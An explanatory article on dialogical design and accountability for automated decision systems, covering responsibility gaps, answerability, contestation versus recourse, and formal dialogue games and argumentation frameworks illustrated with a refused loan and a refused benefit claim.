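# Dialogical Design of AI Systems: Interactive Explanation and Contestation for Accountability

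## What dialogical design is and the problem it addresses

Dialogical design is an approach to building automated decision systems so that the people they affect can question, dispute and change what those systems do. The standard example is a refused loan. A bank's software scores an application below the bank's cut-off, and the bank sends a refusal letter, perhaps without any employee having read the file. The applicant may want to know which facts about her counted and whether the bank has them right. She may also ask why a bank may count such facts, who can reverse the refusal, what she would have to change to succeed next year, and what the bank will do for her if it made a mistake. She would learn only which facts counted from a letter listing the main factors in the score.

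An autonomous system here consists of software, machines and people that together take actions with little or no human supervision. Dialogical design covers all of it: the model, the staff who can overrule it, the records they keep and the procedure for complaints. The bank is the deploying organisation and the applicant is the affected person. The design may include a chatbot, but a bank could do without one if it had a telephone line and a clerk with the authority to change decisions. A fluent chatbot without such a clerk would be much less useful. The main doubt about the approach is whether such a dialogue makes anyone accountable or only makes the system seem accountable.

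### Why an explanation is not yet accountability

People use the word "accountability" loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper on the European Union, Bovens compared it to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a person or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

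Later scholars divide this relationship into three phases. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), which surveys the concept across several disciplines, calls them information, debate and judgment. In the information phase, the bank tells the applicant what it decided and how. In the debate phase, she asks for more information, points out a mistake or objects to the rule, and the bank defends itself or concedes. In the judgment phase, someone decides whether the bank acted properly and what should follow.

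An explanation of the score is only part of the information phase, because Bovens requires an actor to justify its conduct as well as explain it. A bank could publish an accurate description of its model and remain unaccountable, because nobody has questioned the bank and it will face no consequences, however damning the description. Bovens makes the same point about open government, where transparency gives a forum information to use but does not by itself involve scrutiny by any forum.

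Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some would require only reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, but he softens "sanctions" to "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress. He also allows the consequences to come from somewhere other than the forum itself. This matters for the loan applicant, who can question the bank but cannot fine it. Her conversation can still be part of an accountability relationship if a regulator, an ombudsman or a court can bring about consequences for the bank. Otherwise she has, at best, what Cranefield and Oren, following Fox, call soft accountability, in which an institution must produce answers on demand but nobody can punish it or make it compensate her.

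Debate is the phase that work on AI most often leaves out. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, observes that attention usually goes to the request for information and the reply. Even his example of accountability done well skips the debate. In 2020, outside researchers audited the hiring-software company pymetrics, which helped them with its code and had 30 days to address any negative findings before publication. The auditors reached their evaluation among themselves and announced that the company had passed. Kun describes no role for the job candidates whom the software screened.

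### What the applicant might be asking for

The applicant's questions call for different kinds of response, and an organisation can supply one while appearing to supply another.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | How the decision came about | "A missed payment in March lowered your score the most." |
| Justification | Reasons that make the decision acceptable | "Missed payments predict default, and we apply the same rule to everyone." |
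| Contestation | A challenge to a decision already made, in order to change or revoke it | "That missed payment belongs to someone else with my name. Withdraw the refusal." |
| Recourse | A change in one's own circumstances to obtain a better decision in future | "I will pay off my credit card and apply again." |
| Remedy | What someone does to repair a harm | "We have approved the loan, and we will refund the fees you paid because of our mistake." |

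Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, present a framework for distinguishing explanation from justification. The distinction matters in practice because an applicant who knows only how the model reached its score has little basis for challenging the decision. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people need to understand the rationale for a decision as well as the system in order to contest it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adds that the organisation must record a rule, an input or an authority before anyone can contest it.

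Usage of "justification" varies, however. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, keep the term for the defence of using a model at all, for the whole population it will be used on. They separate this from contestation because the burden of proof falls on different people. Developers and deploying organisations must justify a model by showing that it is reliable and fair overall, which takes statistical expertise that no applicant can reasonably supply. In contestation, the affected person has to find the error in her own case, usually with whatever information the organisation chose to give her.

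Recourse and contestation are easy to confuse because both may end with a rejected applicant getting her loan. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes them by whether they take the decision to be correct, as recourse does, or start from the possibility that it is not, as contestation does. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. This is useful advice for next year, but it does not show whether this year's refusal was a mistake. A bank that offers no other explanation or remedy has assumed that its decision was correct.

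Freiesleben and colleagues also define "mistake" precisely. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot know in advance who will, so it estimates each applicant's probability of repayment from recorded features such as income and approves the loan when the estimate exceeds a threshold, τ. Let p(x) be the true probability of repayment given an applicant's true features x. A refusal is *epistemically* contestable if p(x) > τ. In that case, under its own rule, the bank should have approved the loan, but it refused because its model estimated badly or its data were wrong. A refusal is *normatively* contestable if the applicant would have repaid.

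The two definitions can disagree. Suppose the bank requires a 0.9 probability of repayment, the applicant's true probability is 0.8, and she would have repaid. The bank followed its rule correctly but turned away a good borrower. Both definitions rely on principles the bank already accepts, which gives the applicant some leverage in a negotiation that will probably never reach a court. Neither covers the complaint that the threshold is too strict, or that banks should not judge people this way. Freiesleben and colleagues exclude such complaints on purpose, but a dialogue without them is narrow, since they may well be what an affected person cares about most.

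*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a practical test of the procedure itself, which is whether an affected person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. Cranefield and Oren take four types of remedy from Gibbons's work on social accountability: correcting the error, compensating the person harmed, sanctioning those responsible, and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur, which is the only one that does much for future applicants.

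### Who talks to whom

"Dialogue" covers four different conversations in this literature, and a result about one of them rarely carries over to another.

An affected person may talk to the machine itself. Huang and Grote sketch an arrangement in which loan applicants could test a limited number of their own what-if cases on a model, instead of accepting the single counterfactual that the bank selected. An applicant might check whether she would have been approved with the same income but a different postcode. Her results could give her grounds for a complaint, but the machine has no authority to grant the loan, and an apology from it would require nothing of the bank.

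She may instead talk to the organisation through a machine. In *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems*, Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues (2023) propose a mediator agent, a dialogue program that carries questions, corrections and offers between an affected person and an organisation. The organisation's staff remain responsible for what they agree to. This conversation comes closest to Bovens's relationship between an actor and a forum, because a court or regulator can also hold the party giving the answers to account.

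Professionals such as loan officers and doctors question a machine's recommendation for a different purpose, to decide whether to follow it. The danger is overreliance, or following the recommendation when it is wrong. Most conversational explanation systems that researchers have built serve people in roughly this position. Such a conversation may improve decisions, but the applicant or patient takes no part in it.

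Finally, one software agent may give an account to another, or to a human supervisor. Cranefield and Oren illustrate this with a fictional earthquake response. A supply robot arrives hours late, and the human operator asks why. The robot's log shows that it gave way to a rescue robot and then met an obstacle missing from its map. It had not requested a new aerial survey because a rule allowed one only when the map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator cuts the limit to one hour and sends a drone with the supplies. All three phases of accountability are present, and the system improves. But the injured people, whose condition worsened while they waited, ask no questions. An exchange can therefore meet a formal definition of accountability and still leave out the people who were harmed.

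### From expert systems to the Edinburgh project

The idea that explanation needs a conversation is older than present-day machine learning. Expert systems, which applied specialists' knowledge as explicit rules, offered explanations from the 1970s. A user of the medical program MYCIN could type "Why?" to learn the reason for a question and "How?" to see the steps behind a conclusion. In both cases the program displayed part of its chain of rules. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, reviewed the shortcomings of these displays. They were long and repetitive, often had the wrong level of detail, and took no account of what the user already knew. He concluded that an explanation is a "jointly negotiated, emergent feature of a dialogue". He and his colleagues tried out part of his approach in a program that advised people about social security benefits. *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*,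 from the same year, described a program that recorded how it had planned each explanation so that it could handle follow-up questions.

Another obstacle was that the programs' builders had left out the reasons behind the rules. *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris's final report on research funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, criticised "one-shot" explanations and gave the example of a program that advises programmers on their code. An ordinary rule might recommend replacing one command with another. The builder knew that the new command was more general and so made the code easier to maintain, but had not recorded this reason in the program, so the program could not justify its recommendation. Paris and her colleagues had to store the general principles and the steps from principle to rule before their program could give reasons. The demand in *Record Sufficiency*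 for records of rules and authority is a later version of the same requirement. The stakes were lower with expert systems, because people could ignore advice they disliked, whereas a refused loan applicant cannot ignore the decision.

The term "dialogical design" comes from a University of Edinburgh project, "Making Systems Answer: Dialogical Design as a Bridge for Responsibility Gaps in Trustworthy Autonomous ...", which the university announced in November 2021. A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and no one seems to be rightly responsible for it. The project had funding for 30 months from January 2022, under a £33 million British research programme on autonomous systems. The university put the project's grant at over £559,000. The project ended on 31 October 2024, four months later than planned, according to the university's project record. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher,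 led a team of philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, with partners that included the NHS AI Lab and the Scottish government's Digital Directorate. They studied health, public services and finance.

Their central concept is answerability, the duty to respond to those affected. *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability* (Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, 2023) counts explanations as one form of answerability, along with justifications, apologies, restitution, reforms and penalties. The University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers to help make autonomous systems more responsible* (2021) describes the aim of the project's computing side just as broadly, as making machines and people together "better at giving the answers that are owed". Looking back on the project in the University of Edinburgh's *Making Systems Answer*, Vallor distinguishes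 a dialogical approach to moral and legal responsibility from the design of AI systems for dialogue, and says the project joined the two. The connection is uncertain, because Hatherall and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how far a system can satisfy answerability when the software in it is not a moral agent. The project produced a prototype and, in 2025, a handbook for practitioners.

Other research communities pursue much the same aim under different names. Conversational explanation replaces a fixed display with questions and answers about a model's output. Alfrink et al. define contestable AI as systems that stay open to human intervention throughout their lifecycle, including design and development, so an affected group might object before the system makes a decision about anyone. Cranefield and Oren's work on accountable agents comes from research on systems of many interacting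 programs.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Philosophical argument can establish what an organisation owes to the people its systems harm, but not whether any organisation will meet those obligations. Formal rules for dialogue make it possible to prove, for instance, that a challenge always receives a reply, but a reply can follow every rule and still be false. Tests of faithfulness address that problem by checking whether an explanation reports what actually produced the output. They do not assess whether the decision was just. A working prototype proves that someone can build such a system, but if its designers also scripted the organisation's replies, it does not show how a reluctant organisation would behave.

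Interviews and focus groups record what people say they want from an answer, which may not be what they would use. Experiments can isolate how a conversation or an appeal affects understanding or perceived fairness, but they usually involve invented decisions and participants who have nothing to lose. A higher fairness rating is weak evidence of accountability, since a system that responds politely but never changes a decision might earn one too. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 studies with human users, describes the evidence for the benefits of interactive explanations as unclear. The debate phase is poorly measured even among human officials. Kun cites a 2013 study by Brandsma and Schillemans, who found very little quantitative research on it in public administration.

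Statutes and judgments set out what organisations must do, not whether they comply. Only the record of deployed systems can show whether organisations reversed decisions after a challenge, and who paid for the harm. That record over-represents scandals and lawsuits because those are the cases that become public, so it can show that a challenge succeeded or failed in a particular place, but not how often challenges succeed.

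## The philosophical case for making systems answerable

When a bank's model wrongly refuses a loan, the bank may say that nobody there could have foreseen or prevented the mistake. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that this excuse is valid for some machines, and philosophers have debated it since. The philosophical case for dialogical design is a reply to Matthias, based on the idea that someone still owes the applicant an answer even if the excuse clears everyone of blame.

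### Machines that nobody could predict

Matthias starts from the ordinary view that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. An operator who follows a conventional machine's manual knows what the machine will do, and so has control over it and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold, because no manual can list everything it will do.

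One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually fall to a minimum, but it could not have predicted this particular wait. The wait is not an ordinary defect either, because a system has to make errors to learn this way. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine's action to take responsibility for it. A graver example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its makers accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, so some healthy people will suffer.

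The obvious reply is that whoever deployed an unpredictable machine knew it was unpredictable and could have chosen not to deploy it. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024), the main philosophical paper behind dialogical design, attributes this reply to Himmelreich and Johnson. Matthias had anticipated part of it. He grants that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he thinks we cannot realistically give up learning machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control or automated diagnosis. This argument is weaker for a bank, which could lend money without a learning machine.

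Even so, the reply does not settle what the bank owes the applicant. If the model makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced, the bank may have been right to deploy it and done nothing blameworthy, but the applicant has still lost her loan. Legal liability could get her some money, but money would not always be enough. Vallor and Vierkant give the example of a self-driving car that ploughs through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam. A corporate fine would not satisfy the victims if no one was morally blamed.

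*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* defends the view that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In Matthias's elevator example, the problem was that nobody had control, but he has since come to describe it in more political terms. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

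### Who owes the explanation

Matthias's argument concerns what the person who acts could know. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds the person affected by the action, whom he calls the "patient" of responsibility. On the traditional view, which goes back to Aristotle, explanations matter because people must know what they are doing to act responsibly. Coeckelbergh thinks they matter at least as much because the people affected may rightly demand reasons. A banker who cannot say why the software recommended a refusal does not know what she is doing. She also cannot give the applicant reasons, which she owes even if the refusal is correct.

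Coeckelbergh concludes that people must do the explaining. Making a model explainable is only a means to that end, and the model need only be transparent enough for a member of staff to tell the applicant what she wants to know. He recommends asking affected people what they want to know. In high-frequency trading or missile defence, decisions may come so fast that it is always too late to ask "Why?", so he thinks society should consider whether to allow such automation at all.

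He is less able to say which people must explain. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the candidates included the software's developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person using the car and the state regulator. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Coeckelbergh adds a problem of "many things", since a faulty sensor may cause harm only when it interacts with software someone else wrote.

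In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) objects to sending every question about a machine to the people associated with it, because users deal with their devices every day but hardly ever meet the developers. He proposes "technological answerability", the capacity of a device to recognise a demand for an answer and respond to it. An elderly woman whose robotic assistant has dimmed the lights could ask why, and learn that she sleeps better when night-time conditions begin at 19:00. A music app could disclose that a record label had paid for its recommendation. Such answers can be much simpler than a technical explanation, and sometimes an acknowledgement would be enough.

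Tigard models these exchanges on McKenna's account of responsibility as a conversation, in which someone acts, the affected person challenges the act, and the agent accounts for it. He wants only to stop people from feeling cut off from the technology around them, and he sets aside accountability for harm. He limits the proposal to devices for regular personal use, denies that they are moral agents, and concedes that a device that gives answers might also deceive its user. The idea is plausible within those limits. The woman can presumably have her lights turned up again, but a refused applicant has no such control over the bank, and an answer from its software would do much less for her.

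### Why people can owe answers without deserving blame

Vallor and Vierkant reject the premise, shared by Matthias and many of his critics, that the trouble with autonomous systems comes from a lack of knowledge and control. People also lack both. Psychologists have found that hunger, fatigue, stereotypes and recent experience influence people's choices without their awareness. People asked to explain themselves often invent reasons or leave out important parts of the true explanation, and language models do something similar when asked to explain their own errors. If gaps in knowledge and control were enough to remove responsibility, holding one another responsible would make no sense.

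Vallor and Vierkant cite experiments in which subliminal images of a national flag moved voters towards centrist parties, but they note that researchers hotly dispute whether such results replicate. Their argument does not depend on these experiments, because it needs only the more familiar point that people often do not know why they did something and that others still demand answers from them.

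To justify the demand that systems be answerable, Vallor and Vierkant draw on philosophers who hold the agency cultivation view, chiefly Vargas and McGeer. On this view, holding people responsible is justified because it makes them more responsible. Vargas and McGeer follow P. F. Strawson, who in 1962 based his account of responsibility on "reactive attitudes", such as the resentment, gratitude and indignation that people feel towards one another. Vallor and Vierkant compare responsible agency to mountain biking, a skill that takes practice, and contrast it with lactose intolerance, which a person simply has. People learn the skill from the reactions of others. An angry reproach is about a past act, but its main use is to change what the person does next. This can work even on someone who did not fully understand or control the original act, provided they can improve.

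The view also allows for more kinds of answer. In *Technological Answerability*, Tigard follows the philosopher David Shoemaker, for whom being answerable means being able to give one's reasons for acting. Vallor and Vierkant follow another philosopher, R. A. Duff, in preferring the Edinburgh project's broader notion, which also covers apologies, remedies and reforms. In their example, a friend lends you her car, you park it safely, and a passing driver scrapes it. She may reasonably suspect you. Once you explain, she has no reason to be angry, but you still owe her something, such as help with the police report. Meeting that duty makes you a better borrower and preserves her trust. So people can owe answers for harms they are not to blame for, and even for harms they did not cause.

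The argument applies to the people involved in autonomous systems. The philosopher Gogoshin had proposed that a machine that reliably follows moral norms could count as a responsible agent. Vallor and Vierkant disagree because a machine does not understand the norms, and its conduct improves only through designers, users and regulators who do. Dialogical design therefore needs people to understand the complaints it collects. If a bank fed complaints straight into the retraining of its model, the model might improve, but the complaints would not cultivate anyone unless somebody at the bank understood what was wrong.

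### The vulnerability gap

Cultivation works only if the people who must answer can be moved by what the harmed person says to them. A doctor who harms a patient may feel shame and remorse, and may lose her reputation or livelihood. Vallor and Vierkant argue that this vulnerability, together with the patient's own, leads people to change. Software has no such vulnerability, and the people around it often avoid being vulnerable because their organisation keeps them away from those harmed. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap, which exists where no identifiable person both has a relationship of trust with the affected person and is exposed to her response.

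They compare two misdiagnoses that each leave a patient permanently disabled. In one, a clinician diagnoses the patient in person and cannot say, even in hindsight, why she missed the disease. In the other, the patient uploads test results to an autonomous system, and a medical professional only checks samples of its output from time to time.

Nobody can explain the error in either case. Yet the clinician and her patient both know that she must answer for it, even if she was not to blame. The patient's distress may make her humbler about her guesses and quicker to consult a colleague. The patient who uploaded his results, however, does not know whom to ask. The medical professional belongs to a team of engineers and data scientists who have never met the patient, and it is unclear whether any of them would think it was their duty to answer for the error.

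Suppose the medical professional had also invented, built and deployed the diagnostic system by herself. She might understand its error no better than the team did, but she would plainly be the person to answer for it. The gap therefore comes from dividing the work among many people, not from ignorance of how the system reached its diagnosis. This is a good argument about who must answer, but it is weaker evidence that answering improves anyone, because Vallor and Vierkant illustrate that effect without measuring it. A clinician facing an angry patient might become more careful or more defensive, although Vallor and Vierkant do specify that the patient's reaction must not be exaggerated or misdirected.

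Putting a human being in front of the affected person is not enough to close the gap, as Vallor and Vierkant illustrate with an airline desk agent. A decade earlier, the agent could have phoned the operations department and argued a stranded passenger's case. Now she can often do little more than point to an app. The passenger has every reason to be angry and can direct his anger at her, but they both know that she has almost nothing to do with the cancelled flight and cannot fix it. His words can still hurt her, but her hurt does no good since she can't change anything. Vallor and Vierkant consider this a moral injury to the agent too, because her job calls for her to act responsibly and prevents her from doing so.

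A chatbot that only supplies information leaves the loan applicant in the passenger's position, without even the agent. It might tell her, accurately, about the missed payment in March, and she might reply that the payment was not hers and that the refusal has cost her a house. Her reply cannot trouble the software, and it will trouble nobody at the bank unless it reaches an employee. Vallor and Vierkant criticize Tigard on similar grounds, because they regard his exchange of answers as mostly an exchange of information. They do not object to machines giving limited answers, and their criticism would have less force against a mediator agent that passed the applicant's complaint to someone with the authority to act on it.

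In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) question whether information from a machine can count as testimony. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, they argue that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it and to accept criticism if it is wrong, and that a machine can do neither. They compare its output to the squawk of a parrot trained to say "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The squawk may be as reliable as a measuring instrument, but it is not testimony. A person has to vouch for the machine's output, and someone who defends a claim by saying that the machine said so has offered an excuse instead of a justification. Not every philosopher accepts this account of assertion, but even without it, someone has to vouch for the output in practice. An applicant who relies on a bank chatbot's mistaken answer will need someone at the bank to stand by what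 it told her.

The vulnerability gap seems more serious the more one thinks responsibility has to do with feelings. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the recent debate to an old dispute over the importance of the reactive attitudes. Someone who gives them little weight might be satisfied if the bank corrected its records and paid compensation, even if no banker felt ashamed. Vallor and Vierkant would reply that people also need to address one another directly to build trust and to understand themselves as moral agents. That reply seems more compelling for a serious harm, such as a disabling misdiagnosis, than for a minor one, such as a misdirected suitcase.

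### Answering for a faultless error

It is awkward to justify answers by their effect on the person who gives them. If the loan officer retires tomorrow and the bank has already corrected the fault, her answer would cultivate very little. Vallor and Vierkant could say that the practice as a whole needs a justification, even if some exchanges achieve nothing. But the applicant would probably say that the bank owes her an answer because of what it did to her, whatever anyone learns from it.

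Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, gives her a more direct argument. He calls it strict moral answerability, where "strict" means that it does not depend on fault. A person is morally answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

- the person caused the harm, or contributed to causing it;
- the person had an obligation beforehand to guard against harm of that type.

Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who takes every reasonable precaution but runs over a child. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would still be appalling if he shrugged off the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that he owes the parents an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and an acknowledgement of his part in it. When the driver failed to meet his obligation to avoid hitting people, it became an obligation to do the next best thing, which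 includes treating the parents with respect. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of our reactions to the case but says that the argument is not conclusive.

Many people are then answerable for what an autonomous system does, where Matthias saw none. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, designs a car to speed up when the road is clear, but its sensors sometimes mistake a gap in the fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes, which neither choice alone would have caused. Carol and Dan must both answer for the crash, and adding testers, regulators and interface designers to the story would not excuse either of them. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, or be the right person to approach first, but contributing only a little does not cancel the duty. The engineer of a backup system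 that never came into operation has no such duty, because she did not contribute.

Strict answerability differs from strict legal liability, under which a court can punish someone or order compensation however careful they were. The lorry driver can avoid blame by showing that he took care, but he has to come forward to do so. Kiener's conditions would probably make several members of the team answerable for the autonomous system's misdiagnosis. Vallor and Vierkant could accept that and still point out that the patient has nobody to call. Having several answerable people helps the patient little unless the hospital decides which of them will speak to him.

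Shoemaker's view of answerability is narrower than Kiener's. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and that they must in principle be able to say why they did one thing instead of another. The accident reflects nothing about the lorry driver's judgement, so he is not answerable for it. Part of this disagreement is about the word "answerable", since one could deny that it applies to the driver and still think that he should speak to the parents. The disagreement has more substantial consequences for a bank. On Shoemaker's view, the bank's managers must answer for choosing the model and setting the cut-off score, but they might owe no answer for an error they had no reason to expect, even though that is when the applicant most needs one.

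Kiener has also proposed that where a responsibility gap does exist, people involved with the system can choose to close it by taking on answerability, much as they take on an obligation by making a promise. A hospital's head of diagnostics could tell the disabled patient that she will answer for the error, even if nobody was responsible for it until then. Vallor and Vierkant object that this does not fully explain why it matters who takes responsibility. Kiener's proposal also depends on someone volunteering. An organisation could avoid that problem by making answerability a condition of certain jobs. But if those jobs came with no authority, the people in them would be in the same position as the airline desk agents.

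In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) extend strict answerability to AI agents that carry out long series of actions by themselves. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Checking each one would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but she can set its rules in advance, specify when it must consult her, and inspect its records afterwards. They hold her answerable for what it does, regardless of fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Matthias excused the people who use a learning machine because it is unpredictable. If they know this beforehand, it is also a reason for them to prepare, and to expect to answer for what the machine does when their preparation fails.

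### The charge that explanations shift blame

All these arguments assume that answers help identify the people responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations produced by software after a decision can instead shift blame away from those people, and they identify two wrong targets it might fall on.

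The blame might go to the software. People tend to blame those who act for bad reasons, and a program that states its reasons looks as if it acts on them. Shoemaker's definition makes this worse, since a program that can cite reasons may appear to meet it. The blame might also go to the affected person. A counterfactual explanation suggests to the applicant that she could have controlled the outcome, but often she could not. If the bank tells her that she has too little collateral, she may have no way to get more. Designers choose which explanations people see, so they can exploit either mistake to hide their own part in the decision. Lima and colleagues call shifting responsibility onto an algorithm in this way "agency laundering".

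Lima and colleagues warn that adding an explanation to an AI system may shift blame from the designer to the machine. They cite a good deal of research, but much of it is indirect. Experiments have found, for example, that people blame AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges. Those results concern AI systems in general and do not establish that explanations shift blame. It is easier to believe that companies have an incentive to shift it, since a company facing a lawsuit would prefer that the public direct its complaints at the software.

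They accept that explanations are necessary. They want designers to ask at the start whether a decision needs an after-the-fact explanation, to prefer models that people can understand directly, and to avoid explanations that present the algorithm as an agent. They also want designers to test explanations with the people who will receive them, and they call for binding regulation because they do not trust companies to do this voluntarily. One modest way to apply these remedies to the bank's chatbot would be to have it write "the bank refused your application because" instead of "I refused".

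The charge is strongest against a narrow kind of answerability, in which giving reasons completes the duty. It is weaker against the broad kind, because a refund or a change of policy has to come from the bank, even if a chatbot announces it. But a chatbot that apologises warmly could still calm an angry applicant more effectively than one that lists factors, and the managers would never learn of the anger. Whether an apology counts as an answer therefore depends on who makes it and what else that person is prepared to do.

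### What Vallor and Vierkant have not solved

Vallor and Vierkant say they have diagnosed the problem but have only incomplete indications of a solution. They can use the cultivation view to justify new ways of demanding answers, but it does not show how to expose a scattered group of people to the reactions of those they harm.

Vallor and Vierkant consider one proposal, from the philosopher Astola, that groups could develop virtues as individuals do and so become less likely to cause harm. They doubt that this would be enough, because a virtuous group needs a shared identity, and an autonomous system usually involves several organisations that have little in common. A well-meaning employee of a heavily automated company may also have no more power than the airline desk agent. Such an employee can say that everyone is very sorry and hopes to do better, but that will often not satisfy the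 person hearing it.

They expect any solution to resemble whatever works for corporations and bureaucracies, which distanced decision-makers from the public long before machine learning. The solution would have to secure what they call reciprocal moral address, in which the person harmed and someone answerable for the harm can each speak to the other and be affected by the reply. They leave the design of such a solution to future work.

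## Formal rules for dialogues that explain and challenge decisions

Vallor and Vierkant leave open how a conversation between a harmed person and someone answerable should go. Logicians and computer scientists have worked for decades on the narrower problem of writing rules for what each party to a dialogue may say, which replies the other party owes, and when the two may stop. Such rules can require a bank to respond to a question, though they cannot make its manager feel remorse.

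A refused benefit claim illustrates these dialogue rules better than a refused loan, because a benefits agency has published rules that both sides can argue from. Suppose a father applies for a benefit, and the agency's software refuses the claim because the accounts in his name contain more than the savings limit. He holds most of that money in trust for his daughter. The agency does not count trust money as savings, but it requires a document proving the trust and has none on file.

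### Moves, replies and commitments

A dialogue game is a set of rules for a conversation. The rules define which moves participants may make, which replies each move permits, how each move changes a public record of the participants' commitments, and how the dialogue ends. The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed such games in his book *Fallacies* (1970) to prevent people from arguing fallaciously (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, 2025). Many later games instead imitate how people talk in a particular setting.

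Hamblin's commitment store is a record of what a participant has said or accepted and has not withdrawn. A commitment need not be a belief. This is convenient when one participant is an organisation such as a benefits agency, because anyone can read what it has said even though nobody can find out what it believes.

A simple game for the father's claim might have five moves:

| Move | Example | Permitted replies | Effect on the speaker's commitments |
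|---|---|---|---|
| Assert | "Your savings exceed the limit." | Ask why, challenge, concede | Adds the statement |
| Ask why | "Why do you count this account as mine?" | Assert a reason, retract | None |
| Challenge | "I hold that money in trust for my daughter." | Ask why, challenge, concede | Adds the opposing statement |
| Concede | "We accept that you hold it in trust." | None required | Adds the other party's statement |
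| Retract | "We no longer say that your savings exceed the limit." | None required | Removes the statement |

The rule for asking why helps the father most, since the agency must either give a reason for what it said or withdraw it. The record of commitments also helps him. Dialogue games generally require each participant's commitments to be consistent, so an agency that has conceded that the money is held in trust must retract its claim that the money is his savings. But no rule of the game makes the agency pay the benefit, even after it retracts.

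The game also needs a rule for ending the dialogue. If the agency could end it at will, it could do so as soon as the father asked a difficult question, but if the father had to consent, he could keep an official talking indefinitely.

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified dialogues in 1995 by their starting situation and by what the participants want. In an information-seeking dialogue, one party has information the other lacks. In an inquiry, nobody knows the answer and everyone looks for it together. In a persuasion dialogue, the parties disagree and each tries to convince the other. Deliberation is about what to do, and negotiation is about dividing something both parties want. Walton later described an explanation dialogue, in which the parties agree that something is true but one of them does not understand why.

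The classification matters because designers usually build a protocol for one type of dialogue and leave out the moves that other types need. The father might begin by seeking information, move to persuasion when he learns about the missing document, and end by negotiating over back payments. A designer who builds a protocol purely for explanation assumes that he accepts the refusal and only wants to understand it. Cranefield and Oren expect dialogues about accountability to combine several types, and they regard specifying such a mixture as an unsolved problem.

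### Which arguments survive

A dialogue game regulates what people may say, but it need not determine who is right. Many researchers use an argumentation framework for that purpose, an idea Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. A framework is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is a relation of attack between them. If (x, y) is in R, then x attacks y. The framework represents which arguments attack which, but not their content.

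A set of arguments *defends* an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of the set attacks the attacker. The *grounded extension* is the smallest set that contains every argument it defends. To find it, one starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds whatever those arguments defend, and repeats until nothing is left to add. This method is cautious because it accepts an argument only if the chain of defence leads back to an unattacked argument.

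The father's dispute has four arguments:

- (a) The agency refuses the benefit because his savings exceed the limit.
- (b) He holds the money in trust for his child.
- (c) The agency has no trust document on file.
- (d) He supplies the document.

Here b attacks a, c attacks b, and d attacks c. The grounded extension changes each time someone adds an argument:

| Arguments so far | Grounded extension | Result |
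|---|---|---|
| a | {a} | The refusal stands |
| a, b | {b} | The refusal falls |
| a, b, c | {a, c} | The refusal stands again |
| a, b, c, d | {b, d} | The refusal falls again |

In the last row, nothing attacks d, so d is in the set. It defeats c, which was the only argument against b. This reinstates b, and b defeats a. The father did not have to repeat his argument about the trust, because defeating the objection to it was enough to reinstate it. The result shows only that this reason for refusing him has failed, and the agency might have another.

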